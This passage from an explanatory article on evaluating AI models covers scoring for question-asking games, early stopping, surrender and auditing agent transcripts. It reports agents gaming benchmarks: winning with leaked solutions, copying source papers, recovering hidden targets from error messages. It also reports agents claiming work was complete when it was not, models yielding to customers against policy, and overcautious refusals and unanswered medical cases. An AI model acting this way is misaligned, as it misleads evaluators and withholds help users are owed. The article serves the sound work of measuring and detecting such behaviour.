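or 36%. With a single guess, it would be 1%. This is arithmetic about a hypothetical grader, and there is good evidence that the grader in this study did better. GPT-4o made about 3,200 wrong guesses in its 71 failed episodes, and the grader accepted none of them.

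In practice, the grader's errors are not independent, because a model that repeats a guess gives the grader the same text each time. If the model makes only five different wrong guesses in an episode, the risk that the grader accepts one is closer to 5%. Giving credit for any correct guess while using an imperfect grader therefore favours models that vary their guesses, whether or not the variety reflects any reasoning.

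*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference such a rule makes, though on a very different task with no hidden answer. A model replies to someone in a mental health crisis, usually over three turns, and judge models check its last reply against criteria written by clinicians. The paper compared this scoring with a version that gives credit if any reply meets a criterion, except for criteria about harmful content, where every reply must be safe.

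Changing the rule altered 202 of 1,500 verdicts (13.5%), 193 of them from "not met" to "met". Agreement with clinicians fell from 91.2% to 83.2%, and kappa from 0.810 to 0.612. This drop was to be expected because the clinicians were told to grade the last reply, so it doesn't settle which rule is better. A crisis line mentioned in the first reply may still help, but Rein and colleagues point out that the last reply is the one the person is left with. The number of changed verdicts is the more useful result, because it was this large even though most of these conversations gave a model only two extra chances. Some models also gained more than others, so the choice of rule can affect comparisons between them.

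For a puzzle with one hidden answer, scoring the last guess is usually fairer. An evaluator who has the transcripts can compute both scores without rerunning the evaluation. Jhaveri and colleagues have published their models' full outputs, so others could do this for their study. A large gap between the two scores means that a model often guesses the right answer but moves on without recognising it.

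### Cheaper measures of repetition

Expected information gain needs a list of candidates, which most situation puzzles don't have. Several simpler measures need only the transcript, or the transcript and some labelling.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exact repeats | The same question asked again | A new name in the same question |
| Question divergence over the last five questions | Small changes to one sentence | The same idea in new words |
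| Longest run of questions on one topic | The 14 questions about the daughter | Whether the run was justified |
| Longest run of "no" replies | Working through a list, item by item | A fixation that earns an occasional yes |

Exact repeats are the easiest to judge because, if the answerer is consistent, the reply is already known and the gain is zero. A check for exact repeats would not flag the player with the missing daughter, though, because that player named a different person each time.

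Question divergence, the word-overlap measure from LatEval, detects similarity between individual questions. After common words are removed, "Is the daughter taken away by her father?" and the same question about her mother share three of their five distinct words, so the pair has a divergence of 0.40. But the usual score averages over all pairs in the game. In a game of 50 questions, a run of 14 similar ones accounts for only 91 of the 1,225 pairs. If all the other pairs have a divergence of 0.95, the run lowers the average only to 0.91. Computing the score over a moving window of five questions solves this, because the score drops to 0.40 during the run and a simple threshold can flag it.

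Neither version counts "Did Dad take her?" and "Is the father responsible for the girl's disappearance?" as the same question. To catch such repeats, a person or a language model has to label each question with the part of the story it is about. The longest run of questions on one topic is then easy to count and explain, but it depends on how broad the topics are, since "family" would produce longer runs than "father".

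Runs of "no" replies can be counted without any labelling. If each question had an even chance of a yes, 14 questions in a row would all get a no once in 16,384 tries. In situation puzzles, even good players get a no more than half the time. At 70% noes, the chance is about 0.7%, so a run of that length is still worth checking. The threshold for flagging a run should be based on the game's average rate of noes.

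### When persistence is good reasoning

All of these measures can flag a player that is asking sensible questions. In "Fatal Shot", Llama 3 asked three questions in a row about the cause of death after a hint from the host, and it was right to stay on the subject.

Naming one suspect can also be the best available question. If the story makes it 50% likely that the father took the daughter, asking about him gains a full bit of information, however many other suspects there are. The same is true when only two suspects remain. The player's first question or two in the example might therefore have been reasonable, but by the tenth "no" it would have been better to ask whether anyone had taken her at all.

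Persistence can matter even more when several facts are missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* examined which models reached final sufficiency in its logic puzzles, meaning that they had gathered enough information to determine the answer. Across models, the correlation between reaching sufficiency and the number of turns was 0.19 when one fact was missing and 0.66 when three were. Most models could also recover from a poor first question. For 12 of the 14, games in which the first question missed and the second asked for a needed fact reached sufficiency at a rate within five percentage points of games with a good first question. A score that penalised long questioning would have marked down some of the better models on the harder puzzles. These are correlations, so they don't prove that making a weak model ask more questions would help it.

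A rigid pattern of questioning doesn't change with the replies, and an evaluator can test for this directly. One can take the transcript through the reply to the fifth question about the daughter, change that reply from no to yes, and have the model continue. If the model has just learned that her uncle took her and still asks about her aunt, it is working through a list. If it moves on to the uncle's motive, it was following the replies, and the run of similar questions was at worst inefficient. Continuations vary between samples, so it is worth comparing about ten from the original transcript with about ten from the edited one. It also helps to try changing a yes to a no, since a model may adjust after a yes but not after a no.

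## Telling an early stop from a finished inquiry

Continuing to ask questions can be sensible, and so can stopping once the replies have settled the answer. A player that has narrowed eight suspects down to one should name that suspect. A player that names one of three remaining suspects has stopped too early, but if the guess is right, final accuracy gives it the same point. Final accuracy also gives the same zero to players that guess wrong, give up or run out of turns.

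### Four endings

| Ending | What the transcript shows | What final accuracy records | Effect on the score as a measure of inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified answer | The replies rule out every answer but the one given | Success | None |
| Guess made too soon | The model answers with turns to spare, while several answers still fit the replies | Success if lucky, otherwise failure | Too high, by the number of lucky guesses |
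| Surrender | The model gives up or asks for the solution, with turns to spare | Usually failure, but success if it repeats a leaked solution | Too low if it could have gone on, too high after a leak |
| Cut-off | The turn limit or the answerer ends the episode while the model is still asking | Usually failure | Too low if the model was getting closer |

A model can also finish its inquiry and draw the wrong conclusion. Final accuracy correctly counts this as a failure, but better questions would not have prevented it.

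To sort episodes this way, a test has to log who ended each one and whether the replies had determined the answer by then. Fan and colleagues log who ended each episode, with separate counts for timeouts and format errors, but not whether the replies had determined the answer, so their successes still include lucky guesses.

A guess forced by a turn limit can look premature. In the 20 Questions games of *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, the prompt requires the model to name its best guess on turn 20. With GPT-5-mini as the answerer, gpt-oss-20B used 18.8 turns on average in the main set and named the target in only 17% of games, so most of its games probably ended with a forced guess. Calling those guesses premature would blame the model for the limit. Evaluators can test how much the limit matters by raising it. In the study's logic puzzles, a limit of 20 turns instead of 10 made no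 significant difference to how often models gathered enough information.

### Right answers without enough information

MT-InfoSeek, the test suite from the same study, is designed to detect lucky guesses. It contains 5,251 problems and 9,006 tasks in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Except in 20 Questions, each problem withholds *k* facts, where *k* is the smallest number of facts that settles the answer whatever their values are. In the mathematics, logic and biology tasks, a program has the rules connecting the facts, so it can check after each reply whether only one answer remains. Final sufficiency requires only that the replies leave one possible answer, whatever the model then answers.

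The family of four swimming animals (shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle) shows how far final sufficiency and final accuracy can diverge. Suppose a model asks only whether the animal has gills. In the shark game the reply is yes, which is enough to identify the shark. In the other three games the reply is no, and if the model then always guesses "dolphin", it is right in one of them. Its accuracy is 50% because it is right in two of the four games, but its sufficiency is 25% because it had enough information in only one. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

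| Questions before answering | Final accuracy | Final sufficiency | Mean number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| Gills | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| Gills, then eggs if needed | 75% | 50% | 1.75 |
| Gills, eggs, feathers, until one animal is left | 100% | 100% | 2.25 |

Because the animals need different numbers of questions, a count of questions cannot identify the early stops.

Real models show the same gap. In the logic puzzles, the model gets rules about a person called Alice (for example, that she is smart if she is plain and proud) and has to find out whether she has some attribute by asking about others. Each puzzle comes in two versions, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no, so a guess is right half the time. If a model answers correctly whenever it has enough information, and otherwise guesses, its accuracy should be

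$$\text{accuracy} = s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

where $s$ is its final sufficiency. The table compares this prediction with the results for puzzles with three missing facts.

| Model | Final sufficiency | Accuracy predicted from guessing | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 72.0% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.0% | 78.0% | 71.0% |
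| Gemini-3-Flash | 40.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 27.5% | 63.8% | 61.8% |

For 12 of the study's 15 model configurations, the prediction is within 3.5 points of the actual accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash therefore seems to have reached 67.5% accuracy by solving 40% of the problems and guessing right on about half of the rest. Guessing also narrows the gap between models. GPT-5 leads Gemini-3-Flash by 55 points in sufficiency but by only 30 in accuracy.

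In the most extreme case, a biology task, the model has to work out whether a marker gene ends up on or off. With four starting values missing, Qwen3.5-35B asked an average of 0.8 questions per task. It never had enough information but was right 48.5% of the time.

Where guesses rarely succeed, accuracy can instead fall below sufficiency. On school mathematics problems with four missing numbers, gpt-oss-120B had enough information in 60.1% of tasks but gave the right number in only 31.8%. So in at least 28% of tasks, it could have worked out the answer but didn't. On the medical tasks, even models that had collected every necessary finding were less accurate if they had asked for them in the wrong order.

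Nobody can compute final sufficiency for a situation puzzle, because there is no list of possible explanations. Question relevance can serve as a rough substitute if it counts only the key clues that the replies confirmed before the guess.

### Why models stop short

One explanation is that models know something is missing but misjudge how much. When the researchers asked them how many facts a logic puzzle lacked, with choices from zero to four, the models answered zero for only 0.6% of puzzles. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, even though two of the choices were too low and two were too high. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of puzzles with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three.

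GPT-5 misjudged the number but still gathered enough information when it played, because it usually kept asking after the replies had settled the answer. In puzzles with three missing facts, it asked too many questions 81.5% of the time and stopped at exactly the right moment only 14% of the time, compared with 13.5% for Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5 mostly erred by asking too much and Gemini-3-Flash by asking too little, but final sufficiency penalises only asking too little. A model that asked about everything would score 100%, so the measure should be reported with a count of unnecessary questions.

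To test whether stopping early held the models back, the researchers rejected any answer given before the model had asked *k* questions and told it to ask another question. On puzzles with three missing facts, Qwen3-30B's sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 56.0% to 65.7%. GPT-5-mini gained 2.9 points and gpt-oss-20B (at its high reasoning setting) gained 0.7, but neither gain was statistically significant.

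The researchers acknowledge that a rejection signals to the model that it doesn't know enough yet. They interpret the gains as evidence that correction can bring out an ability models don't use unprompted. Even when Qwen3-30B had to ask at least three questions before an answer was accepted, it still lacked the necessary information in almost half of the puzzles. Early stopping therefore explains part of its low score, and poor choice of questions explains much of the rest. The logic itself was not the main difficulty, since the model solved 97.6% of these puzzles when it received all the missing facts at the start.

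Even the ordinary prompt for these puzzles warns the model that the initial facts are insufficient and that it must not guess. Removing the warning lowered Qwen3-4B's sufficiency by 14.1 points but had no measurable effect on GPT-5-mini. Evaluators comparing early stopping across tests should therefore check whether the prompts included such a warning.

### Answers that come before the instructions are complete

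Models also answer too soon when a user is about to tell them more. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025; ICLR 2026) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. The user later adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model given only the first two facts might answer three hours, but the melting makes the correct answer five.

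Fifteen models were tested in more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six kinds of task, including writing code, solving mathematics problems and summarising documents. On average, they scored 39% lower when they got the instruction in pieces over several turns than when they got it all at once. Splitting the instruction did little harm by itself, since the models still got 95.1% of the original score when the same pieces came in a single message.

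For the code and mathematics tasks, Laban and Hayashi grouped the conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. (In the other four tasks, models nearly always did so in the first turn.)

| Point in the conversation of the first attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher in the last group than in the first. Laban and Hayashi conclude that attempting a solution too early hurts performance, because a model makes assumptions in its first solution and doesn't drop them when later messages contradict them.

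However, the table shows a correlation, and the rules of the simulation may produce part of it. A conversation ends at the first correct attempt, or when the user has nothing left to reveal. Suppose a model makes its first attempt in turn 3. If the attempt is right, the conversation ends there, so the attempt came at 100% of the conversation's length. If it is wrong and the conversation runs to turn 6, the same attempt came at 50%. If Laban and Hayashi measured progress against the actual length of each conversation, as their description suggests, every correct first attempt falls into the last group, and the earlier groups contain only conversations whose first attempt was wrong. Harder problems could also cause both early mistakes and lower final scores.

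Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the earlier conversation does damage. After a conversation in which the user gave the information in pieces, the user repeated all of it in one last message and the model tried again. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still about 14 points below the 90.9 it scored when it got the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. Its own early answers are a plausible cause of the gap, though the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the rest of the conversation.

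### Asking for the diagnosis first or last

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled when models could answer. They split 1,035 medical cases into pieces of evidence and showed 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the question and the possible diagnoses came first, with an instruction to wait until the evidence was sufficient. The model could answer at any point and change its answer later. In the other version, the question came last, so the model couldn't answer early. The table gives the results for four models on MedQA, the largest set of cases.

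| Model | First answer (question first) | Final answer (question first) | Answer (question last) | Cases without an answer (question first) | Cases without an answer (question last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 21.7% | 2.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.1% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 50.3% | 0.3% |

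GPT-5-mini corrected its early answers as evidence came in and finished with about the same score as when it couldn't answer early. Answering early therefore lowers its score by about 18 points if the first answer ends the episode, but hardly at all if the last answer counts. Med42-v2-70B finished 11 points lower when the question came first. Across the datasets, it had answered 99.9% of cases on seeing the question and the options, before any evidence, and it seems not to have revised many of those answers. The explanation from Laban and Hayashi therefore fits some models much better than others.

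Early answers are usually right. Fang and colleagues report that over 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, but only 18.5% of those early answers were wrong. As in MediQ, the opening symptom and answer options often point to the right diagnosis.

Certain clues can also trigger an early answer. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer right after the laboratory results in 75.0% of cases when they came in turn 2 of 10, but in only 13.9% when they came in turn 5 and 8.3% when they came in turn 10. These percentages fit a sample of only 36 cases, but a difference of 27 cases to 5 would still be far too large for chance. Evaluators can check other tests for this pattern by seeing whether first answers cluster after one type of clue.

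### Surrender

Dong and colleagues did not count surrenders. The medical cases show why it can be a mistake for anyone counting them to assume that the puzzle was too hard for the model.

MedGemma-27B gave no final answer in half of the MedQA cases when the question came first, even after receiving all the evidence. When the question came last, it answered nearly all of the same cases and got 75.6% of its answers right. So it could attempt a diagnosis, and the instruction to wait had probably made it too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

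MedGemma-27B left about half of the cases unanswered, so its final accuracy of 76.4% must refer only to the cases it answered. It was right in about 38% of all cases. Comparing the 76.4% with another model's accuracy over all cases would make MedGemma-27B look twice as accurate as it was.

An evaluator can test whether a model gave up because it couldn't solve the puzzle by refusing to accept the surrender, as MT-InfoSeek did with early answers. The software tells the model that it has turns left and must go on, and the evaluator counts how many of these puzzles it then solves. If it solves few, inability is the more likely explanation. The answerer must not reveal the solution when play resumes, or the model can win as it did in the apple puzzle. Giving up can also be correct. Several of the original τ-bench tasks were impossible, which the people who wrote their answer keys had missed.

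### Leaving a long task early

Agents given hours to work often stop long before they have to. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs of AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agents themselves ended 65.6% of the runs, at a median of 32% of the time budget.

These tasks have no hidden answer. A program scores each version of the work and the best version counts, so continuing can't lower the score. To estimate what more time would have added to each run that ended early, Zheng and colleagues looked for another run of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment and was still going. Those runs gained 4.8 more points out of 100 by the deadline. The agents that continued may have had more promising ideas left, so the agents that stopped might have gained less by continuing.

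In 86.7% of the early stops, the agent claimed in its last message that the work was complete. This claim is weak evidence that the task was finished. Agents tended to stop just after submitting a version of their work, and that version was a new best only 26% of the time. Their current score did not predict whether they would stop.

Early stopping also changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used 21% of the budget. Out of seven models, they ranked seventh and sixth by progress per unit of budget, but second and first by progress per unit of time worked. The second measure favours models that stop early, because progress is usually fastest at the start, but the two still ranked first and third between 5% and 20% of the budget. A score at the deadline therefore reflects both how well a model works and how long it works before stopping.

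### When stopping is the right decision

Stopping early can be the best choice when a task is hopeless or each step uses a lot of resources. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when they should give up. They recorded complete runs of five models on four kinds of task, including repairing software and managing a warehouse. Then they replayed each run up to every turn and asked the model to estimate how much more it would need to spend or to say that it couldn't finish the task within its budget.

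In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, ending each run at the first "impossible" rating would have cut token use in failed runs by 28% to 64% and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what else the tokens could be used for. If 100 runs use the same number of tokens each and 40 of them fail, saving 64% of the tokens used by the failures frees enough for about 26 more runs. If the rule also ends four runs that would have succeeded, that leaves about six new attempts for each lost success. At a 60% success rate, those six would produce more than three successes. A company with a queue of similar tasks should accept this trade, but a hospital with one patient has no other task to use the saved tokens on.

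GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, 64.1%, but it wrongly labeled the task impossible at 6.6% of the points tested in successful runs. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 28.2% and 2.2%. Because the rule applies at every turn, a long run has many chances of a false alarm.

These agents continued with hopeless tasks, while the AutoLab agents abandoned promising ones, perhaps because they usually had something to submit. In both cases, the decision to stop was only loosely related to how much the agent could gain by continuing.

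### Putting a price on questions and mistakes

A test that penalises every early stop would mark down the sensible ones, and a test that ignores early stops rewards lucky guesses. The way out is to state what a question costs. For a puzzle, the net score of an episode could be

$$\text{net score} = \text{correct} - c \times \text{questions}$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and $c$ is the price of a question. (Zheng and colleagues use the same form for long tasks, with the best score so far minus a price for time.) For the four animals at a price of 0.05, asking until one animal is left gives 1 − 0.05 × 2.25, or 0.89, and guessing at once gives 0.25. Above a price of one third, guessing at once becomes the best plan. Asking about gills and then guessing is never the best plan, whatever the price. When questions are cheap it pays to go on, and when they are expensive it pays not to start.

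Scoring can also penalize wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $w$ points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $w/(1+w)$, which is 50% when $w = 1$. A model that has learned only that the animal has no gills has a one-in-three chance of being right, so it should ask another question or give no answer.

The medical results show how the weight given to wrong answers affects a real comparison. If the accuracies refer to answered cases throughout, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 73% of all MedQA cases right and 5.3% wrong when the question came first, and 89% right and 8.6% wrong when it came last. Its extra caution with the question first avoided about 3 wrong diagnoses per 100 cases but lost 16 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis does at least five times as much harm as a right one does good, which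 might be true in medicine but wouldn't be for wrong answers in a puzzle.

A benchmark designer can also fail a model outright for acting too early. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) includes 35 Chinese-language tasks in which the model must hold back until a condition is met. In one, a user at a drug manufacturer asks for a plan to quarantine a batch, although none of the agreed triggers has occurred. A model that writes the plan scores zero for the task, however good the rest of its reply is.

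Designers also have to decide whether to tell the tested model the penalty for each question. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, the model can't adjust to it, so a net score partly measures whether the model's questioning habits happen to suit the penalty the designer chose. But announcing a budget can change the stopping behaviour the test is meant to measure, which is why the standard MT-InfoSeek prompts don't mention one. Running a sample of tasks both ways would show how much the announcement matters.

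## Sampling and reading the reasoning path

A transcript can show what a score doesn't, such as whether a model won with a leaked solution or gave up on a puzzle it could have solved. But there are usually too many transcripts to read them all. The eleven models that Dong and colleagues audited played 1,936 games. At five minutes per game, one person would need about 160 hours to read every transcript. Evaluators therefore read a sample, or have a language model read everything and then check a sample of its judgments themselves.

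### Which transcripts to read

Sampling wins and losses separately makes failures easier to find, because shortcuts occur among the wins and surrenders among the losses. Dong and colleagues found 53 invalid successes, which is 2.7% of all games but 14.4% of the 368 wins. For a 95% chance of seeing an invalid success, a reader would have to sample 108 games from the full set but only 20 from the wins.

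These numbers come from a short formula. If a share $p$ of episodes has a fault, the chance that $n$ random transcripts include at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

or 59 transcripts for a fault in 5% of episodes and 29 for a fault in 10%. This assumes that the reader recognises the fault every time. If the reader catches only a share $s$ of the faults, $p \times s$ takes the place of $p$.

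| Share of episodes with the fault | Reader catches all | Reader catches 80% | Reader catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, assume that people catch 80% of faults and language models catch 50%. They therefore recommend ruling out a fault rate of 5% only after a person has read about 75 transcripts, or a language model about 120, without finding a fault.

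A clean sample doesn't prove that the fault is absent. If a perfect reader finds none in $n$ transcripts, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), so the rate could be about 3% even if 100 transcripts are clean.

The formula also treats transcripts as independent, which they often aren't. If a task has a loophole, ten runs of it may all show the same fault, so a reader learns far more from 60 transcripts of 60 tasks than from 60 transcripts of six. Faults can also cluster by model. Llama-3.1-8B accounted for 12 of the 17 puzzle swaps, so a reader who sampled only other models' games might have missed the problem. Anyone comparing models needs a sample from each. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also advises reviewing transcripts again when a new model takes an old test, because the model may find new ways to cheat.

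Some episodes are worth reading even if they aren't in the random sample. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) collect advice from several evaluation groups, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They suggest reading wins that took suspiciously few steps, runs that came close to a limit, tasks where repeated runs got very different scores, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They add that a reader can save time by reading only the start and end of some transcripts. In a situation puzzle, the obvious place to look for a leak is the last few rounds before a win.

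Such picks are good for finding faults but can't show how common they are. For a rate, the reader needs random picks within each group and has to weight the groups by size. Suppose someone reads 60 of the 368 wins and finds 9 faulty, then reads 60 of the 1,568 losses and finds 3 faulty. The raw rate is 12 in 120, or 10%. The weighted estimate is

$$\frac{368 \times 0.15 + 1568 \times 0.05}{1936} \approx 0.069$$

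or 6.9%, because the sample contained far more wins than the games did.

### What losses can hide

Reading the transcripts of failed tasks can reveal that a model never attempted them. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and reported refusals and tool faults among the problems. Mohl and colleagues report that one model refused roughly 30% of its tasks by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers. A program that only checks whether the model submitted something would count those refusals as wrong answers.

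Searching for typical phrases finds only some of the cases where a model gives up. Dubois and colleagues searched the transcripts of a cybersecurity test for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. Using a language model with written definitions worked better. When they checked its judgments, they found a way of giving up that the definitions had left out, in which the tested model declared the task unsolvable and stopped. They added it to the definition and ran the search again.

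Other failures come from flaws in the test. When the research group Transluce analysed transcripts from a coding test, it found that software packages were missing. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*.

Two models can also have the same score but fail in very different ways, which matters when choosing between them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* looked at 13 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to succeed in all five runs, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer roughly four times as often.

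### Three questions about each episode

A reader who looks only for "cheating" will flag too much, since models often do odd things that don't affect the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgment into three questions: what shortcut did the test make available, did the model use it, and did the score reward the result? The table applies these questions to two episodes from earlier sections and two from the paper's audit.

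| Episode | Shortcut available | Used by the model | Rewarded by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple puzzle | The host gave the full explanation | Yes, as its final guess | Yes |
| Phone support for John Smith | The customer gave his details unasked | Yes, but it didn't seek them | Partly, since the rest of the task remained |
| Program that combines two tables | The expected result was in a readable file | No, the agent wrote a working program | No |
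| Summary of a book chapter | The grader gave full marks to an empty file | No, the agent had simply stopped | Yes |

The last two rows show why the questions must stay separate. The agent that combined the tables could have copied the expected result but earned its score honestly. The agent that was supposed to summarise the chapter did not plan to exploit anything, yet its perfect score was worthless. Similarly, a player that asks for the solution to a puzzle and is refused has not exploited anything, and its later win may be genuine.

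The answers should then be counted separately for wins and losses, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends. If a shortcut appears almost only in losses, it can't have raised the score much. If a supposed cause of failure is more common in wins, its definition is probably wrong.

### HackDetect

Shao and colleagues turned the three questions into an auditing method called HackDetect. It works on finished runs and starts by collecting the evidence for each one in a bundle:

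- the specification, which covers the task, what the agent may use, what should stay hidden and how scoring works
- the full record of the agent's actions
- whatever the agent submitted
- the grader's output
- a score for the same task without the shortcut, if there is one.

A program first searches the record for anything that might matter, such as a file the agent opened or an unusual score, and deliberately picks out too much. Each item has a pointer to its exact place in the record, such as an event number or a range of lines in a file. A judge model, GPT-5.5, then answers the three questions for one item at a time. It can open other files in the bundle, but it can't run code, go online or change the score.

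The judge must also support its verdict with pointers to specific events or lines, and HackDetect rejects any pointer to one that doesn't exist. To call a score misleading, the judge normally needs evidence showing what the agent did, how this affected the submission, and that the grader gave credit for it. If the fault lies entirely in the grader, as with the empty summary, evidence from the grader is enough.

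In one AutoLab task, for example, the agent had to find a sorting network for 16 inputs, which is a fixed series of comparisons and swaps that puts any 16 values in order. The goal was to use as few comparisons as possible. The task description mentioned a known network with 60 comparisons, whose design is public. The agent submitted that design and got full marks. The judge found no sign of a search in the agent's record, so it concluded that the score rewarded recovering a published answer.

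If the task is meant to measure searching, it is fair to count the use of a known sorting network as cheating. An engineer who needed one would look it up, though, and nobody would call that cheating. The verdict depends on the task's specified purpose, which is a good reason to write that purpose down before reading any transcripts.

The same kind of bundle would work for a situation puzzle. It would contain the solution, the rules for the answerer, the transcript, the final guess and the verdict, with turn numbers as the pointers. For the apple puzzle, a reader could cite the turn in which the model asked for the real reason, the reply that revealed it, and the guess that repeated it. A second reader could check all three in a minute.

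### The gap between the two scores

When there is a comparison score, Shao and colleagues measure the effect of the shortcut as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

where the first score is the one obtained with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. They report five such gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | What raised the score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
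| Chapter summary (WildClawBench) | Full marks for an empty file | 1.00 |
| Engineering task (EdgeBench) | A loophole in the grading software | 0.859 |
| Simulation task (EdgeBench) | Hidden targets worked out from error messages | 0.835 |
| Finding causes in data (MLS-Bench) | The order of the variables gave away the answer | 0.621 |
| Scientific problems (Frontier Science) | Copying from the source paper | 0.447 |

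The gaps are large, but they come from five cases where a comparison was available. EdgeBench reported two of them, and Shao and colleagues constructed the MLS-Bench case as a probe. The range of 0.45 to 1.00 therefore shows how much a shortcut can add to a score, but it doesn't tell us how much a typical shortcut adds.

The Frontier Science figure is also an indirect measure of the source paper's effect on scores. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403, which gives exactly the reported gap. If the figure comes from these two averages, it compares different runs rather than the same runs with and without the paper. The runs that didn't match may have been weaker for other reasons, or may have involved harder problems. Rerunning the tasks with access to the paper blocked would measure its effect more directly.

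Whether a strategy counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. In the EdgeBench simulation case, an agent submitted more than 400 attempts and used the errors to reconstruct the hidden targets. This is a shortcut in a test of engineering, but in a guessing game, working out a hidden answer from feedback is the skill being tested.

### What the HackDetect audit found

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, mostly of agent tasks such as repairing software or searching the web. None of the tasks was a question-and-answer game, so the rates they found don't apply to situation puzzles, though their method does.

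They found a fault in 431 runs, or 18%. But 331 of these came from Frontier Science, where agents often found the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. Without that benchmark, the rate was 5.3%. Five sets of runs had no faults, and five others contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so even 5.3% isn't an estimate of the fault rate for agent benchmarks in general.

Frontier Science and AutoLab had almost the same fault rates, 67.0% and 66.7%, but the figures measure different things. For Frontier Science, Shao and colleagues examined only successful runs, and 67.0% of those had a misleading score. For AutoLab, 66.7% is the share of tasks with a shortcut available, not the share on which agents cheated. It includes the task of combining two tables, which the agent solved honestly.

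### Correcting for an automated reader's mistakes

HackDetect's judge makes mistakes, like any automated reader. Two numbers describe them. *Sensitivity* is the share of faulty episodes that the reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound episodes that it leaves alone. If the true fault rate is $\pi$, the share of all episodes that the reader flags is

$$f = \pi \cdot Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

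with $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 20% of episodes. The true rate of faulty episodes is then (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 12.5%. In 1,000 episodes, 125 are faulty, and the reader flags about 112 of them along with about 88 of the 875 sound ones. About 44% of the flags are false alarms, even though the reader judges 90% of episodes correctly.

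Real readers can be much worse. Mohl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for four kinds of fault in agent transcripts, and compared their judgments with those of human graders. The last column below applies the formula to a reader that has the measured error rates and flags 20% of episodes.

| Fault | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if 20% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
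| The agent could get at the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 7% |
| The agent could get at the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 41% |
| The answer was easy to guess | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 86% | 8% |
| The answer was easy to guess | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 94% | 37% |
| The tools were broken | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 89% | 14% |
| The tools were broken | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 92% | Impossible |

The same 20% flag rate can correspond to a true rate of 7% or 41%, so it means little without the reader's error rates. The last row is impossible because a reader with those error rates would flag at most 17% of episodes, even if every one were faulty. An estimate above 100% or below zero suggests that the error rates don't fit the transcripts.

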